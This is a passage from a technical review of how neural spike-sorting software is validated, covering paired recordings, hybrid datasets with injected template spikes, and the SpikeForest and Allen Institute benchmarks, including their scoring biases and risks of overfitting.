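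Even in this favourable group, some neurons had many spikes that a sorter could miss. Sorters usually set their detection threshold between two and six times the noise, so a spike in that range may or may not be detected. Eight of the 12 neurons had 5% or less of their ordinary spikes in that range, but three had 32%, 38% and 64%. This can be hard to see from a neuron's average spike size. The neuron with 64% had an average spike of 68 µV, with a standard deviation of 32 µV, on an electrode with 13 µV of noise.

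That neuron fired 4,640 times in about seven and a half minutes. The same electrode recorded some 37,000 other deflections at least as large as the neuron's typical spikes, so no threshold could have isolated it. A sorter would have had to rely on the shape of the spikes and their pattern across electrodes.

### Spikes that shrink within a burst

The hippocampal recordings had already shown spikes shrinking when a current pulse forced a neuron to burst. Allen and colleagues measured the same effect while the mice watched moving patterns, counting a spike as part of a burst if it came within 20 ms of the previous one. In the neuron with the largest spikes, the first spike of a burst averaged 345 µV on the nearest electrode and the fourth averaged 100 µV. Its later burst spikes were also 1.7 times as wide on average.

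The pipette was inside this neuron, so its recording showed why the extracellular spike shrank during a burst. Late in a burst, spikes often started before the membrane voltage had returned to its resting level, and they rose more slowly. The extracellular signal follows the rate at which the voltage inside the cell changes. Between the first and fourth spikes, that rate fell from 97 to 31 mV per millisecond, and the extracellular spike shrank by nearly the same proportion.

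The effect varied between neurons. In eight of the 12, burst spikes were on average more than 10 µV smaller than the rest. Including them lowered a neuron's average rate of rise by 15% in layer 5 of the cortex but by only 2% in layers 2 and 3, nearer the surface. A researcher comparing firing between these layers could therefore mistake a difference in detection for a difference in activity.

Allen and colleagues did not run a full sorter. They moved a threshold $\theta$ across the signal of the nearest electrode and recorded two numbers at each setting: the share of true spikes that crossed it, $R(\theta)$, and the number of false crossings divided by the number of true spikes, $f(\theta)$. Plotting $R$ against $f$ and stopping where false crossings equal true spikes gives the area

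$$\text{PAUC} = \int_0^1 R \, df,$$

which is 1 if some threshold separates the neuron perfectly. Leaving out the later spikes of each burst raised this area by 0.04 on average. That is a modest loss, and with 12 neurons it only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. It also covers detection alone. A sorter may detect every spike of a burst and still put the early and late ones into different units, as one of the operators in the hippocampal study did.

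To test whether more electrodes help, the team filtered each electrode's signal to resemble the voltage inside the neuron, combined the results by linear regression, and applied the same thresholds. Detection was better with 64 electrodes than with one, two or four. It was also better than with eight, but that difference was no longer significant under a stricter statistical test. This method is fitted to the pipette's own recording, so it estimates how much information the electrodes contain. A sorter without access to that recording may recover less.

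### A sorter against a supervised classifier

Yger and colleagues ran a sorter, SpyKING CIRCUS, and compared it with the kind of classifier used to compute the best ellipsoid error rate for tetrodes. The error in the table is the average of the share of spikes missed and the share wrongly included. They also repeated the analysis after deleting half or three quarters of the electrodes, so one neuron can appear as more than one case.

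| Recordings | Cases | Classifier's error | Sorter's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse retina, larger spikes | 37 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Mouse retina, smaller spikes | 22 | 11.1% | 15.2% |
| Rat cortex, low classifier error | 2 | 13.9% | 14.8% |
| Rat cortex, smaller spikes | 24 | 64.0% | 67.8% |

If the two kinds of error were equally common, an error of 4.8% would correspond to an accuracy of about 0.91, and 15.2% to about 0.74. Yger and colleagues call the sorter's performance near optimal. This is fair for the retina, although the sorter still made nearly twice as many errors as the classifier on large spikes. Another sorter, Kilosort, performed similarly on the retinas with all electrodes in place, with an error of 4.2% compared with the first sorter's 4.4%.

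In the rat cortex recordings that Neto and colleagues made, the "near optimal" sorter still got the majority of spikes wrong in most cases, and so did the classifier. The spikes were too small for the classifier as well, so the sorter wasn't wasting good data. But only two cases were good enough to show whether it could sort a cortical neuron accurately, which is very little evidence.

The scoring was also generous, because if the sorter had split the known neuron into several units, the neuron was compared with whichever combination of units gave the lowest error. SpikeForest's rule would have penalized the split. Yger and colleagues tested their automatic merging step separately and found that it came close to this best combination.

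As with the tetrodes, the classifier's error isn't a strict lower limit, so a sorter that equals it may still have room to improve. The retina recordings also lasted only about five minutes, which made the test easier because the probe had little time to drift relative to the tissue.

The true spike times also depend on a detection step. Spampinato and colleagues released the retina data in 2018 as *Ground truth recordings for validation of spike sorting algorithms*, with a threshold for the pipette's signal that they had adjusted by hand for each recording. The exact threshold hardly matters when the pipette picks up large spikes, but when the spikes are small, a threshold set too high omits real ones from the ground truth. If a sorter finds those spikes, they are wrongly counted as false positives.

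### What one known neuron can show

A paired recording measures how many of the known neuron's spikes a sorter missed and how many foreign spikes it included in the matching unit. It can also reveal a split, because the neuron's spikes turn up in several units. It can't show whether the foreign spikes came from one neighbour, several neighbours, or noise, and it can't be used to count spurious units.

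Thousands of spikes from one neuron give a precise error rate for that neuron, but how well they support a claim about sorting in general depends on the number of neurons tested. Suppose a sorter did well on all 12 neurons in a benchmark. Even if those 12 were a random sample, the sorter could still fail on up to 22% of all neurons at the 95% confidence level, since $0.78^{12}$ is about 0.05.

Paired recordings don't sample neurons at random, because an experimenter has to reach the cell with a pipette and hold it, usually under anaesthesia, and for sorting tests its spikes must also be visible on the probe. Reporting accuracy separately for each spike size removes some of this bias, because the results then don't depend on how many large spikes the benchmark contains. It does not help if neurons that are easy to patch differ in other ways, such as how often they burst or how many active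 neighbours they have.

The pipette can also affect the neurons being recorded. In the Neuropixels experiments it contained a potassium-rich solution, which makes neurons fire more, and the London team warned that this would inflate firing rates close to the recorded cell. During one recording, a neuron's spikes shrank from about 120 to 90 µV, and the team couldn't rule out pipette damage as a cause.

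Neurons that rarely fire are the hardest to include in paired recordings. When a cell in the London experiments was silent, the team tried to make it fire by changing the voltage or current at the pipette, and discarded it if that failed. Harris and colleagues suspected that spikes from normally silent hippocampal neurons contaminated other units during ripples. Such neurons are the least likely to appear in a paired recording.

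## Hybrid datasets with known spikes added to real recordings

In a hybrid recording, the experimenter chooses the neuron's spike size, position and firing rate instead of having to accept whichever neuron a pipette happens to hold. The experimenter can also repeat the process thousands of times.

### Building a hybrid recording

The construction starts from a unit that a sorter has already separated cleanly from its neighbours. The experimenter averages the unit's spikes to get a template $w$, takes a real recording $s(t)$, and adds a scaled copy of the template at each chosen time:

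$$h(t) = s(t) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, w(t - t_i).$$

Here $h(t)$ is the hybrid recording on all channels, $t_i$ is the time of the $i$-th added spike and $a_i$ is its size relative to the template. The experimenter then runs a sorter on $h(t)$ and scores the unit that best matches the times $t_i$.

Adding known spikes to a real recording follows the model that template matching assumes, with the recording in place of the noise term. The added spikes sometimes overlap with those of real neurons, and their waveforms then sum. In the double impalements in the locust, overlapping spikes added almost exactly linearly, which supports this part of the model.

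The experimenter adds an average waveform because a single recorded spike contains noise. Copying that spike into an already noisy recording would raise the noise by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ during the spike, and a sorter might detect the increase. Averaging removes most of that noise, but it also removes the natural variation between spikes, which the experimenter can only partly restore by varying $a_i$.

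As with a paired recording, nobody knows the true spike times of the other neurons, so a hybrid recording can't be used to count spurious units. Adding many neurons at once would give more scores per run, but each addition makes the recording less like the original. Experimenters therefore add a few at a time and sort many versions of the same recording.

### Masked KlustaKwik and spikes of varying size

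Kadir, Goodman and Harris (2013) used hybrid recordings in *High-dimensional cluster analysis with the Masked EM Algorithm* because they had no paired recordings from probes with many channels. They took a neuron's average waveform from one recording, the "donor", and added it to another, the "acceptor", made with the same electrode in a different brain. Both recordings were made in rat cortex with a 32-channel probe.

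They wanted to test a new clustering method. Programs that model each neuron's spikes as a normal distribution had worked well on tetrodes, where each spike has 12 features. Three principal components from each of 32 channels make 96. To describe one cluster in $p$ dimensions, such a program has to estimate a centre, a covariance matrix and a weight, which together contain

$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2} + p + 1$$

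numbers. That is 91 numbers for 12 features and 4,753 for 96. Any one spike reaches only a few channels, so most of its 96 features contain nothing but noise or the spikes of distant cells, and these still affect the clustering.

The new method, masked EM, adapts expectation-maximization, the standard procedure for fitting a mixture of normal distributions. It gives every feature of every spike a mask between 0 and 1. The mask is 1 for a feature well above the noise, 0 for one below a lower threshold, and in between otherwise. The algorithm treats a feature with mask $m$ as a real measurement with probability $m$ and as a random draw from that feature's noise with probability $1-m$. A fully masked feature ($m = 0$) looks the same for every spike, so it can't influence which cluster a spike is assigned to. A spike visible on five channels has 15 unmasked features, and by the same formula,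 describing a cluster of such spikes takes only about 136 numbers.

Kadir and colleagues first tried masked EM on 20,000 artificial points from seven normal distributions in 1,000 dimensions. It recovered the seven clusters perfectly over a wide range of settings. Classical EM did no better at any setting than putting all the points into one cluster. Kadir and colleagues report that masked EM came close to optimal performance both on these points and in spike sorting. The artificial points suited masked EM, though, because they came from the kind of distribution it assumes. Beating classical EM is also weak evidence of how masked EM compares with sorters that work on other principles.

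*Spike sorting for large, dense electrode arrays* (Rossant, Kadir and colleagues, 2016) describes Klusta, a sorter built around masked clustering. In one hybrid dataset that accompanies this work, each added spike has a random size between 50% and 100% of the original, to imitate a bursting neuron. A sorter succeeds if it puts all the added spikes, and no others, into one cluster, so both splits and merges count as failures.

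Varying the size stretches the neuron's cloud of spikes along one direction, much as bursts did in the hippocampus, but some real bursts change the spikes more. Allen and colleagues recorded a neuron whose spikes shrank by more than two thirds within a burst and also became wider. Scaling a template can't make it wider. Spikes in a real burst also shrink progressively, whereas the random sizes don't depend on how recently the neuron fired. A sorter could therefore assign all of the hybrid neuron's spikes to one unit and still split a real neuron into several.

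### Moving a unit with SHYBRID

A laboratory can also make hybrid data from a single recording of its own. *SHYBRID* (Wouters and colleagues, 2020) presents an open-source program for this, intended for researchers who want to choose a sorter or adjust its settings for their own probe and brain region. The program takes a manually checked unit from an earlier sorting and moves its spikes to different channels on the same probe.

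The program moves the unit's known spikes to different channels because the earlier sorting may have missed some of the neuron's spikes. Suppose a neuron fired 1,000 times and the earlier sorter found 900 of those spikes. If the unit stayed where it was and the earlier sorting served as ground truth, a perfect sorter would find all 1,000 spikes, and 100 of them would count as false positives. Its accuracy would be 0.9, while the earlier sorter, compared with its own output, would score 1.0. If the program moves the 900 known spikes, the 100 missed ones stay on the old channels, where a good sorter will assign them to a different unit.

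Moving the unit amounts to subtracting its spikes in one place and adding them in another:

$$h(t) = s(t) - \sum_i a_i\, w(t - t_i) + \sum_i a_i\, w'(t - t_i),$$

where $w'$ is the template $w$ shifted along the probe. SHYBRID works out a separate $a_i$ for each spike by finding the scaling at which the template best fits the recorded voltage. If $x_i$ is the stretch of voltage around the spike, the least-squares value is

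$$a_i = \frac{\langle x_i, w\rangle}{\langle w, w\rangle},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two waveforms point by point and sums the products. Noise, an overlapping spike or a mistake in the earlier sorting can make this value unrealistically small or large. The user looks through the fits in order of size and sets a lower and an upper limit, and the program leaves out spikes beyond them. An automatic mode sets cautious limits and moves each unit to a random place.

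The program also sets the template to zero on channels that contain only noise, and the user has to choose a time window long enough for the waveform to return to zero at both ends. With a shorter window, each subtraction or addition would leave a small step in the voltage.

Even with a good template, subtraction doesn't remove the neuron completely. What remains of each moved spike is

$$r_i = x_i - a_i w,$$

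which contains the background and any part of the spike whose shape differs from the template. If a 200 µV spike differs from its scaled template by 15% at some point, a bump of 30 µV remains. With 10 µV of noise, that is below a detection threshold of four standard deviations, but a 25% difference would leave 50 µV and cross it. Spikes that the earlier sorter missed, and those outside the user's limits, remain at full size. These leftovers can produce extra units at the old location. They should rarely affect the score of the moved unit, because they are on other channels.

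If the earlier sorter wrongly included some spikes from another neuron, the ground truth at the new location is still correct, because the program inserts a copy of the template at each listed time. Each of those times is therefore a true spike of the artificial neuron, although the mistake makes the neuron's firing pattern less realistic.

The user can also control how hard the test is by choosing where on the probe to move a unit. The program colours each channel by its average spike rate, and a unit moved to a busy area is usually harder to sort because its spikes overlap with others more often.

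### The Allen Institute benchmark

The largest of these tests comes from the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics, which needed to choose a sorter for its own recordings. In *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues compared two versions of Kilosort, the most widely used family of sorters for Neuropixels probes. They used 36 recordings from Neuropixels 1.0 probes and 60 from the newer Neuropixels 2.0, whose four shanks they treated as separate recordings. They made five hybrid versions of each recording and added ten artificial neurons to each, for a total of 4,800.

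The templates came from libraries of earlier recordings. For the older probe, the team used 2,183 templates from 37 probe insertions. For the newer one, they took 5,694 templates from a probe with more closely spaced electrodes and interpolated them to fit the new spacing. They rescaled each template to a size between 50 and 200 µV and made each artificial neuron fire at random times, 15 times a second on average.

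A long recording poses a further problem because the probe drifts relative to the tissue, and the waveforms of real neurons change as it does. An added neuron with a fixed template would stay still while its neighbours moved. The team therefore estimated the drift from the original recording and shifted each added template along the same path. If $d(t)$ is the estimated displacement at time $t$, the added signal becomes

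$$\sum_i a_i\, w\big(t - t_i;\, d(t_i)\big),$$

in which the second argument says how far to shift the template along the probe.

The team scored every unit the sorters returned, without manual correction, and counted two spikes as a match if they fell within 0.2 ms of each other. Kilosort4 did better than Kilosort2.5 on all three scores. The table gives its advantage as a standardised effect size, where zero means no difference.

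| Score | Neuropixels 1.0 | Neuropixels 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.276 | 0.408 |
| Precision | 0.272 | 0.232 |
| Recall | 0.319 | 0.415 |

The gap was widest for neurons with an SNR below 10. Kilosort4 also found more neurons overall. Even when an accuracy of 0.2 was enough to count a neuron as found, Kilosort2.5 found 3,046 of the 4,800 added neurons and Kilosort4 found 3,652. Kilosort4 therefore still missed nearly a quarter of them, although their spikes were at least 50 µV.

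Among the neurons that both sorters found, Kilosort4 had higher recall but slightly lower precision than Kilosort2.5. Kilosort2.5 missed more neurons overall, which probably explains its lower precision in the table, where the average covers all the added neurons and each missed one lowers it. Refractory violations, an internal quality metric, also suggested slightly more contamination in Kilosort4's matched units, so a laboratory that relied on this metric alone would have preferred the less accurate sorter.

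The institute had already made Kilosort4 its default sorter in November 2024, and Buccino and colleagues write that these results motivated the change. Kilosort4's developers had reached the same ranking with their own hybrid data.

The team then used the same design to test whether compressing the recordings harmed the sorting. They compared lossless compression, which reduces the files to less than a third of their size, with lossy compression, which discards some detail and reduces them to as little as a seventh. Kilosort4's scores did not change significantly on the older probe, but its accuracy fell slightly on the newer one, with effect sizes of 0.08 to 0.13. Even at the strongest compression setting, Kilosort4 did better than Kilosort2.5 did on data with no detail discarded.

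Buccino and colleagues describe the overall effect as minimal and say that the quality of the detected units stayed the same. They base the second claim on two internal metrics, refractory violations and the share of the recording in which a unit was active. But the number of added neurons that Kilosort4 found, again with an accuracy of at least 0.2, fell from 3,612 with lossless compression to 3,405 at the strongest setting. The two metrics don't reflect this loss of 207 neurons because they are calculated only from the units that were detected.

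Both comparisons required a lot of computing, because each sorting run tests only ten known neurons. The comparison of the two sorters took 26 hours on many machines at once, and the team estimates that a single workstation would have needed more than 70 days. The Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics also publishes hybrid recordings for others to use, in its *Extracellular Electrophysiology Hybrid Evaluation Benchmark*.

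### Whether the scores carry over to real neurons

All three methods take their templates from units that a sorter has already found, so using them to measure how well sorters work is somewhat circular. Suppose a sorter finds 80% of the neurons near a probe, with an accuracy of 0.95 for each, and misses the rest entirely. Its true average accuracy is 0.76. If the added neurons all resemble the ones it can find, its score on the hybrid benchmark will be close to 0.95.

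Rescaling the templates reduces this bias, because the experimenter can turn a neuron with large spikes into one with small spikes. The Allen Institute's benchmark rescaled its templates, although the team doesn't present this as an answer to the bias. Moving a unit to a crowded part of the probe can also make it harder to sort. Neither step reproduces neurons that sorters miss for other reasons, such as an unstable waveform. Neurons that rarely fire are also missing, but they are easier to add because the experimenter can choose a low firing rate. At 15 spikes a second, an added neuron fires 54,000 times an hour, which gives the sorter plenty of examples to estimate the template.

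Paired recordings provide an independent check on results from hybrid data, since the experimenter finds the neuron with a pipette rather than a sorter. Both kinds of data favour some neurons over others, but for different reasons, so doing well on both is a stricter test than doing well on either alone. Yger and colleagues tested SpyKING CIRCUS on both.

Another concern is that the added spikes suit template matching too well. Each one is an exact copy of a template, apart from its size and position, which is what a template-matching sorter assumes. A clustering sorter that can handle changes in shape does not score higher for it. The three methods vary the template in different ways. The Klusta dataset uses random sizes, SHYBRID uses sizes fitted to real spikes, and the Allen Institute adds drift. SHYBRID's sizes are the most realistic for bursts because they shrink in the right order.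 But none of the three methods reproduces the spike widening that Allen and colleagues saw inside bursts.

This matters less for the Allen Institute's main comparison, because both versions of Kilosort match templates and should benefit in similar ways. It would matter more in a comparison between Kilosort and a sorter that relies on clustering alone. The added drift could also favour one method, because if the estimated path is wrong, the artificial neurons will move differently from the real ones around them, and a sorter that makes the same mistake when it corrects for drift will have an advantage.

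Timing raises a similar difficulty because real neurons often fire together with their neighbours, while spikes added at random times seldom coincide with such events. In the hippocampal recordings, this synchronous firing made sorting much less accurate during ripples. Suppose ripples take up 1% of a recording but contain 20% of a real neuron's spikes, and the sorter misses 50% of both real and added spikes during ripples and 10% at other times. It will miss 18% of the real neuron's spikes overall, but only 10.4% of the spikes from an added neuron that fires at random.

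SHYBRID avoids part of this problem because the moved unit keeps its original spike times, so it still fires more during ripples if the real neuron did. But its new neighbours are not the cells it originally fired with, so any closer relationship between particular neurons no longer affects the test.

Buccino and colleagues acknowledge that their random spike times may not match the firing in the original recordings. They suggest estimating how the activity of nearby neurons rises and falls, and making the added neurons follow the same pattern. They also suggest placing more of the added neurons where real ones are dense. Their templates, they note, came from different brain regions than the recordings. They have not yet tested whether any of these changes would affect the accuracy scores.

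## SpikeForest and its comparison of ten sorters

By 2020 a laboratory could choose among many free sorters, but most of the evidence about their accuracy came from their developers. Magland and colleagues built SpikeForest so that one group could run the popular sorters on the same recordings, score them by the same rule and publish all the results.

In some of the tests on hybrid and paired recordings, developers still evaluated their own methods, as Kadir and colleagues did with their clustering method and Yger and colleagues did with their sorter. In such papers the developer picks the recordings, the rival sorters, their settings and the measure of accuracy. The new sorter can come out ahead without any cheating, because its developer has often spent months adjusting it to the kind of recording used in the test and may know the rivals only from their manuals. Readers can't easily check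 whether the rivals ran with sensible settings. They also can't combine the results of two such papers, because the recordings, software versions and accuracy measures usually differ.

Few laboratories could compare the sorters themselves. Each sorter needed its own file format and supporting software, so laboratories rarely had more than one or two installed, and researchers often chose whichever was easiest to set up or already in use. A few groups had started public comparison websites, but Magland and colleagues describe these as small or unfinished, and nobody maintained them.

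Even a neutral comparison can underrate a sorter that was installed incorrectly. Magland and colleagues also tried an eleventh sorter, YASS, but it performed so poorly that they suspected a mistake in their own installation. They contacted its developers, couldn't resolve the problem and left YASS out. A less extreme mistake would have made the sorter look mediocre without raising suspicion.

### What went into the database

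The database held 650 recordings from eleven laboratories, with about 35,000 ground-truth units. Magland and colleagues grouped the recordings by origin into 13 study sets, although the table in their paper lists 14 sets with 688 recordings.

The paired recordings include neurons from rat hippocampus, from the cortex and from mouse retina, many of them from experiments described in earlier sections. Magland and colleagues added 29 new ones from awake, moving mice, which partly answers the objection that paired recordings come almost entirely from anaesthetised animals. For the new recordings, the experimenters glued the second electrode to the probe, about 20 µm from its surface, so they didn't have to steer a pipette towards the probe during the experiment.

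Five laboratories supplied simulated recordings. The simplest add artificial waveforms to Gaussian noise, and one of the most elaborate simulates a column of 708 neurons with realistic shapes and synaptic connections. The remaining study set has three people's separate sortings of one recording instead of ground truth.

Nearly all of the 35,000 units are artificial. A paired recording contains one known neuron, so the paired sets supply fewer than 300 units, under 1% of the total. A hundred of these come from single channels that Magland and colleagues extracted from other paired recordings to test sorters designed for single wires. The size of the database is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly it tests sorters on real neurons.

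Most of SpikeForest's recordings last about ten minutes, whereas an experiment can run for hours. When reviewers asked whether the results would hold for longer recordings, Magland and colleagues simulated recordings of 5 to 80 minutes. Accuracy stayed steady for every sorter when the probe didn't move. When the probe drifted, accuracy generally fell as recordings got longer, except with IronClust, Kilosort and Kilosort2.

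### Running the sorters without human correction

Magland and colleagues packed each sorter into a software container, which fixes the version of the program and everything it depends on. Each sorter received the raw recording and used the same settings throughout a study. The team then compared the output with the known spike trains, without merging, splitting or deleting units by hand. The whole comparison took 380 hours of processor time, or three to four hours on a cluster, so the team could repeat it whenever a developer changed a sorter.

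Leaving out manual correction makes the comparison reproducible but unlike ordinary practice, because most laboratories still corrected their sorters' output by hand. A person can repair some splits in a few seconds, so a sorter that splits neurons may be more useful to a laboratory than its score suggests.

Some runs crashed or exceeded the one-hour limit, and the team had to decide how to score them. Leaving them out would have helped sorters that crashed on difficult recordings, as the team had seen happen. Counting them as zero would have made a sorter look far less accurate than it was when it worked. Magland and colleagues instead estimated the missing accuracy by linear regression. For a sorter $j$ that failed on recording $r$, the estimate has the form

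$$\hat{a}_j(r) = \beta_0 + \sum_{c} \beta_c\, a_c(r),$$

where $a_c(r)$ is the accuracy of sorter $c$ on that recording, the sum runs over the sorters that never failed in that study set, and the coefficients $\beta$ come from the recordings on which $j$ did finish. A sorter that usually does slightly worse than the others thus gets a slightly lower score than theirs on the recording it failed.

This is a reasonable estimate of accuracy, but it doesn't show how often a sorter fails. Kilosort and Kilosort2 crashed more often than the other sorters, and both failed on every recording in one simulated set. The website marked the affected averages with an asterisk.

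### No overall winner

The main results, from March 2020, use two measures. The first is the average accuracy over all ground-truth units with an SNR above 8. With 10 µV of noise, a unit's average spike must exceed 80 µV to be included, so this measure covers only neurons that stand out clearly. The second is the number of ground-truth units with an accuracy above 0.8, whatever their SNR. Website visitors could change both thresholds, and Magland and colleagues warn that conclusions can depend strongly on the SNR threshold.

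| Sorter | Developers used SpikeForest data to improve it | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| SpyKING CIRCUS | Yes | Among the best average accuracies in ten study sets, but much lower when ranked by number of units above 0.8 |
| IronClust | Yes | Among the best averages in eight sets, especially on simulated and drifting recordings; no crashes |
| Kilosort2 | No | Among the best in six sets; more accurate than others on some faint neurons |
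| MountainSort4 | No | Among the best in six sets, especially with tetrodes and single channels |
| Kilosort | No | Lower average accuracy than Kilosort2, but more units above 0.8 on simulated recordings |
| Tridesclous | Yes | Among the best on the retina and two simulated sets; much less accurate on most others |
| HerdingSpikes2 | Yes | Close to the best on the retina, somewhat less accurate elsewhere; not suited to tetrodes |
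| JRCLUST | No | Less accurate than its successor, IronClust, on most sets |
| Klusta | No | Much less accurate on most sets, but found the most units above 0.8 on the human-sorted set |
| WaveClus | No | Run only on single channels, where it came close behind MountainSort4 |

The type of probe made a large difference. MountainSort4 was the most accurate sorter on single channels, which four of the other sorters couldn't process. This also affects the counts in the table, since Kilosort2 had fewer study sets to do well in than SpyKING CIRCUS.

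The choice of measure could also reverse a ranking. Suppose a recording contains ten known neurons. One sorter reaches an accuracy of 0.78 on every neuron, while another reaches 0.95 on six and 0.30 on four. The first has the higher average, 0.78 against 0.69, but the second has six units above 0.8 and the first has none. A researcher who needs a few trustworthy neurons would do better with the second sorter. The average also leaves out neurons with an SNR below 8, which the count includes. Kilosort2 had a higher average accuracy than Kilosort, most clearly on paired recordings, but Kilosort found more units above 0.8 on simulated recordings, particularly those from tetrodes.

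### Opposite errors in real and simulated recordings

Average accuracy also doesn't show how precision compares with recall. Precision was generally much lower than recall for most sorters on the paired recordings, but it was often higher on the simulated recordings.

Precision and recall both have the number of matched spikes as their numerator, so for a single neuron, precision is lower than recall exactly when the unit contains more spikes than the neuron fired. The best-matching units tended to contain too many spikes in real recordings and often contained too few in simulated ones.

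Magland and colleagues think this may mean that the simulations, despite their sophistication, do not yet reproduce the firing and noise of real recordings. In the hippocampal recordings, Harris and colleagues found that false positives rose more than missed spikes during ripples, and suspected that normally silent neurons were contaminating the units of active ones. Several of the simulators place each neuron's spikes at random, so they produce no ripples and could miss this source of error. Those that use Gaussian background noise also lack the faint spikes of distant cells, which a sorter might add to a unit by mistake.

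But part of the gap could come from errors in the ground truth. A pipette recording can miss real spikes, which then count as false positives when a sorter finds them, whereas simulated ground truth includes every spike. These omissions would lower precision on paired recordings even if the sorters made the same mistakes there as on simulated ones. They are unlikely where the pipette recorded spikes of several millivolts, so comparing the paired recordings with the strongest and weakest pipette signals would help to separate the two causes. Magland and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

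Precision was also lower than recall on the human-sorted recordings, and errors in the reference may well be the reason. The operators in the tetrode experiments usually missed more spikes than they wrongly included. If the people who sorted the SpikeForest recordings did the same, a sorter that found the spikes they missed would score lower on precision.

Whatever its cause, the reversal limits what a developer can learn from simulated recordings. Someone who improves a sorter using only simulations will often gain the most by recovering missed spikes, but in the paired recordings, foreign spikes seem to be the larger problem.

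### Spurious units at no cost

SpikeForest scores each known neuron only against its best-matching unit, so returning extra units can never lower a neuron's accuracy. If two clouds of spikes might belong to one neuron, a sorter could return them both separately and combined, and SpikeForest would score whichever version was right. None of the ten sorters is known to do this, but the scoring favours sorters that return many units over those that leave out doubtful ones.

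Magland and colleagues report that Kilosort2 produced the most spurious units on the simulated recordings, a result that didn't appear on the website. The original Kilosort usually has to produce some spurious units too, in order to reach the number of units the user sets in advance.

Buccino and colleagues counted such units on a simulated recording of 250 neurons. Kilosort2 returned 415 units, of which 147 (over a third) were spurious and another 21 were duplicates. SpikeForest's rule would not have counted any of these 168 units. Kilosort2 can automatically remove units with many refractory violations. This step reduced the spurious units to 93 but also lost four well-detected neurons, and about a quarter of the remaining units still corresponded to no neuron. Tridesclous returned only 189 units, very few of them spurious or duplicates.

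The problem seems to occur in real recordings too. When two experts separately checked the 446 units that Kilosort2 had found in a mouse recording, both rejected the same 174. Nobody knows whether each rejection was correct, but a laboratory that trusted the sorter's high accuracy and skipped this check would have analysed a set of units of which both experts considered nearly 40% false.

Magland and colleagues acknowledged the omission and planned to report the share of spurious units for simulated recordings, where every neuron is known. They also wrote that having many spurious units makes a sorter less credible and its output much harder to correct by hand.

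### A ranking that one neuron can change

One of the paired sets contains 15 neurons from the cortex, but only 11 had spikes large enough for any sorter to find. Magland and colleagues calculate that a single wrong split or merge can shift a sorter's average accuracy on this set by as much as 0.05, which they say can be enough to decide which sorter comes first. For example, if a split lowers the accuracy for one neuron from 0.95 to 0.40, the average over 11 neurons drops by 0.55/11 = 0.05.

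The rat hippocampus set has 93 recordings, so if all of its neurons counted, the same mistake would shift the average by only about 0.006. The other paired sets made with multichannel probes contain between 18 and 29 neurons each. A sorter's rank "among the best" on one of these sets may depend on how it handled two or three difficult neurons. The table above counts the sets in which each sorter did well, so it gives a set of 15 neurons the same weight as one with thousands.

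### Developers who test on the benchmark

All SpikeForest recordings and their ground truth are public, so a developer can adjust a sorter until it scores well on them. The score may then overstate how well the sorter works on new recordings, a problem known as overfitting.

Some developers used SpikeForest's test recordings to optimise their sorters. Magland and colleagues sent preliminary results to the developers of all ten sorters in mid-2019 and encouraged them to make improvements. When reviewers asked which sorters had been optimised on the recordings, Magland and colleagues marked four: SpyKING CIRCUS, IronClust, HerdingSpikes2 and Tridesclous. The first two also ranked among the best in more study sets than any of the other eight.

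Members of the team had also developed some of the sorters they were testing. James Jun, the paper's second author, developed IronClust and JRCLUST. Magland and Alex Barnett had helped to write MountainSort4, and Samuel Garcia was a developer of Tridesclous. Some of the simulated recordings also came from developers of sorters in the comparison, including one set distributed with Kilosort2 and another used in developing JRCLUST and IronClust. SpikeForest therefore didn't completely remove the bias of the older comparisons, but it made that bias much easier to see, because it reports each study set separately and anyone can rerun the tests.

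Magland and colleagues expect any overfitting to be small, and certainly smaller than the bias in a paper that introduces a single sorter. They argue that a few dozen settings can hardly fit 650 varied recordings, especially since each sorter used the same settings for all of them. They add that all the code is public, so anyone could spot a sorter with special rules for particular recordings. They think the benefit of better sorters far outweighs the remaining risk.

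The argument about settings is convincing, but it doesn't cover changes to the algorithm itself. A developer can try many versions and keep those that raise the score. The 650 recordings also aren't independent tests. Recordings from one simulator share the same kind of noise and the same rules for placing spikes, so a change that suits one of them will probably suit the rest. Inspecting the code wouldn't reveal this overfitting, because the change might look like an ordinary improvement.

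The results don't settle the matter. Tridesclous and HerdingSpikes2 had the same opportunity as the two leaders but remained weak on most sets, while Kilosort2 and MountainSort4 did well without that opportunity. SpyKING CIRCUS improved over several months of testing on SpikeForest, but it would have improved whether its developers were fixing real faults or fitting the benchmark.

The usual test is to score sorters on recordings that are kept secret. Magland and colleagues decided against this for SpikeForest because outsiders could not then examine the errors, but they accept that both secret and public benchmarks will be useful in the long run.

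The human-sorted set is the clearest case of a sorter being tested on data its developers already knew. Its 21 recordings all come from a single tetrode session in rat hippocampus that three people had sorted independently. MountainSort4 came first, which Magland and colleagues call unsurprising because its developers had used the same data to build it. A high score on this set means a sorter agrees with the people who sorted it, including where they were wrong. The nine operators in the tetrode experiments made very different errors on the same neuron, so agreement with any one of them would have been weak evidence of accuracy.

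### The site and its data since 2020

Magland and colleagues intended SpikeForest to keep up with new sorters and recordings. The Simons Foundation's *SpikeForest* page still describes a continuously updating website, but in their 2026 paper on the Allen Institute's pipelines, Buccino and colleagues write that the benchmark doesn't include more recent algorithms and gives an outdated picture. Kilosort4, released in 2024, is missing. Buccino and Garcia, who helped build SpikeForest, have continued to work on SpikeInterface, which now lets laboratories run such comparisons themselves.

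The comparison depended on a small team to stay current. According to *SpikeForest2*, the website's code repository, outsiders could upload a new recording but then had to ask Magland to include it in the tests.

Part of the original 1.3 terabytes of data is still available through DANDI, a public archive for neuroscience data. *SpikeForest ground truth datasets* (Magland, Jun and colleagues, 2023) contains 125 files totaling 135.5 GiB, about a tenth of the original. The collection last changed in January 2026 and is still an unpublished draft, so researchers who use it can't cite a fixed copy.

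Developers still test new sorters on SpikeForest, but they now choose which recordings to use. *SimSort* (2025) introduces a sorter trained on simulated data. Its tests include 18 tetrode recordings from SpikeForest, nine with drift and nine without. Each recording contains 10 to 15 known units with an SNR of at least 3. Magland and colleagues used a minimum of 8, so the average accuracies in the two papers aren't comparable.

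## Internal quality metrics tested against ground truth

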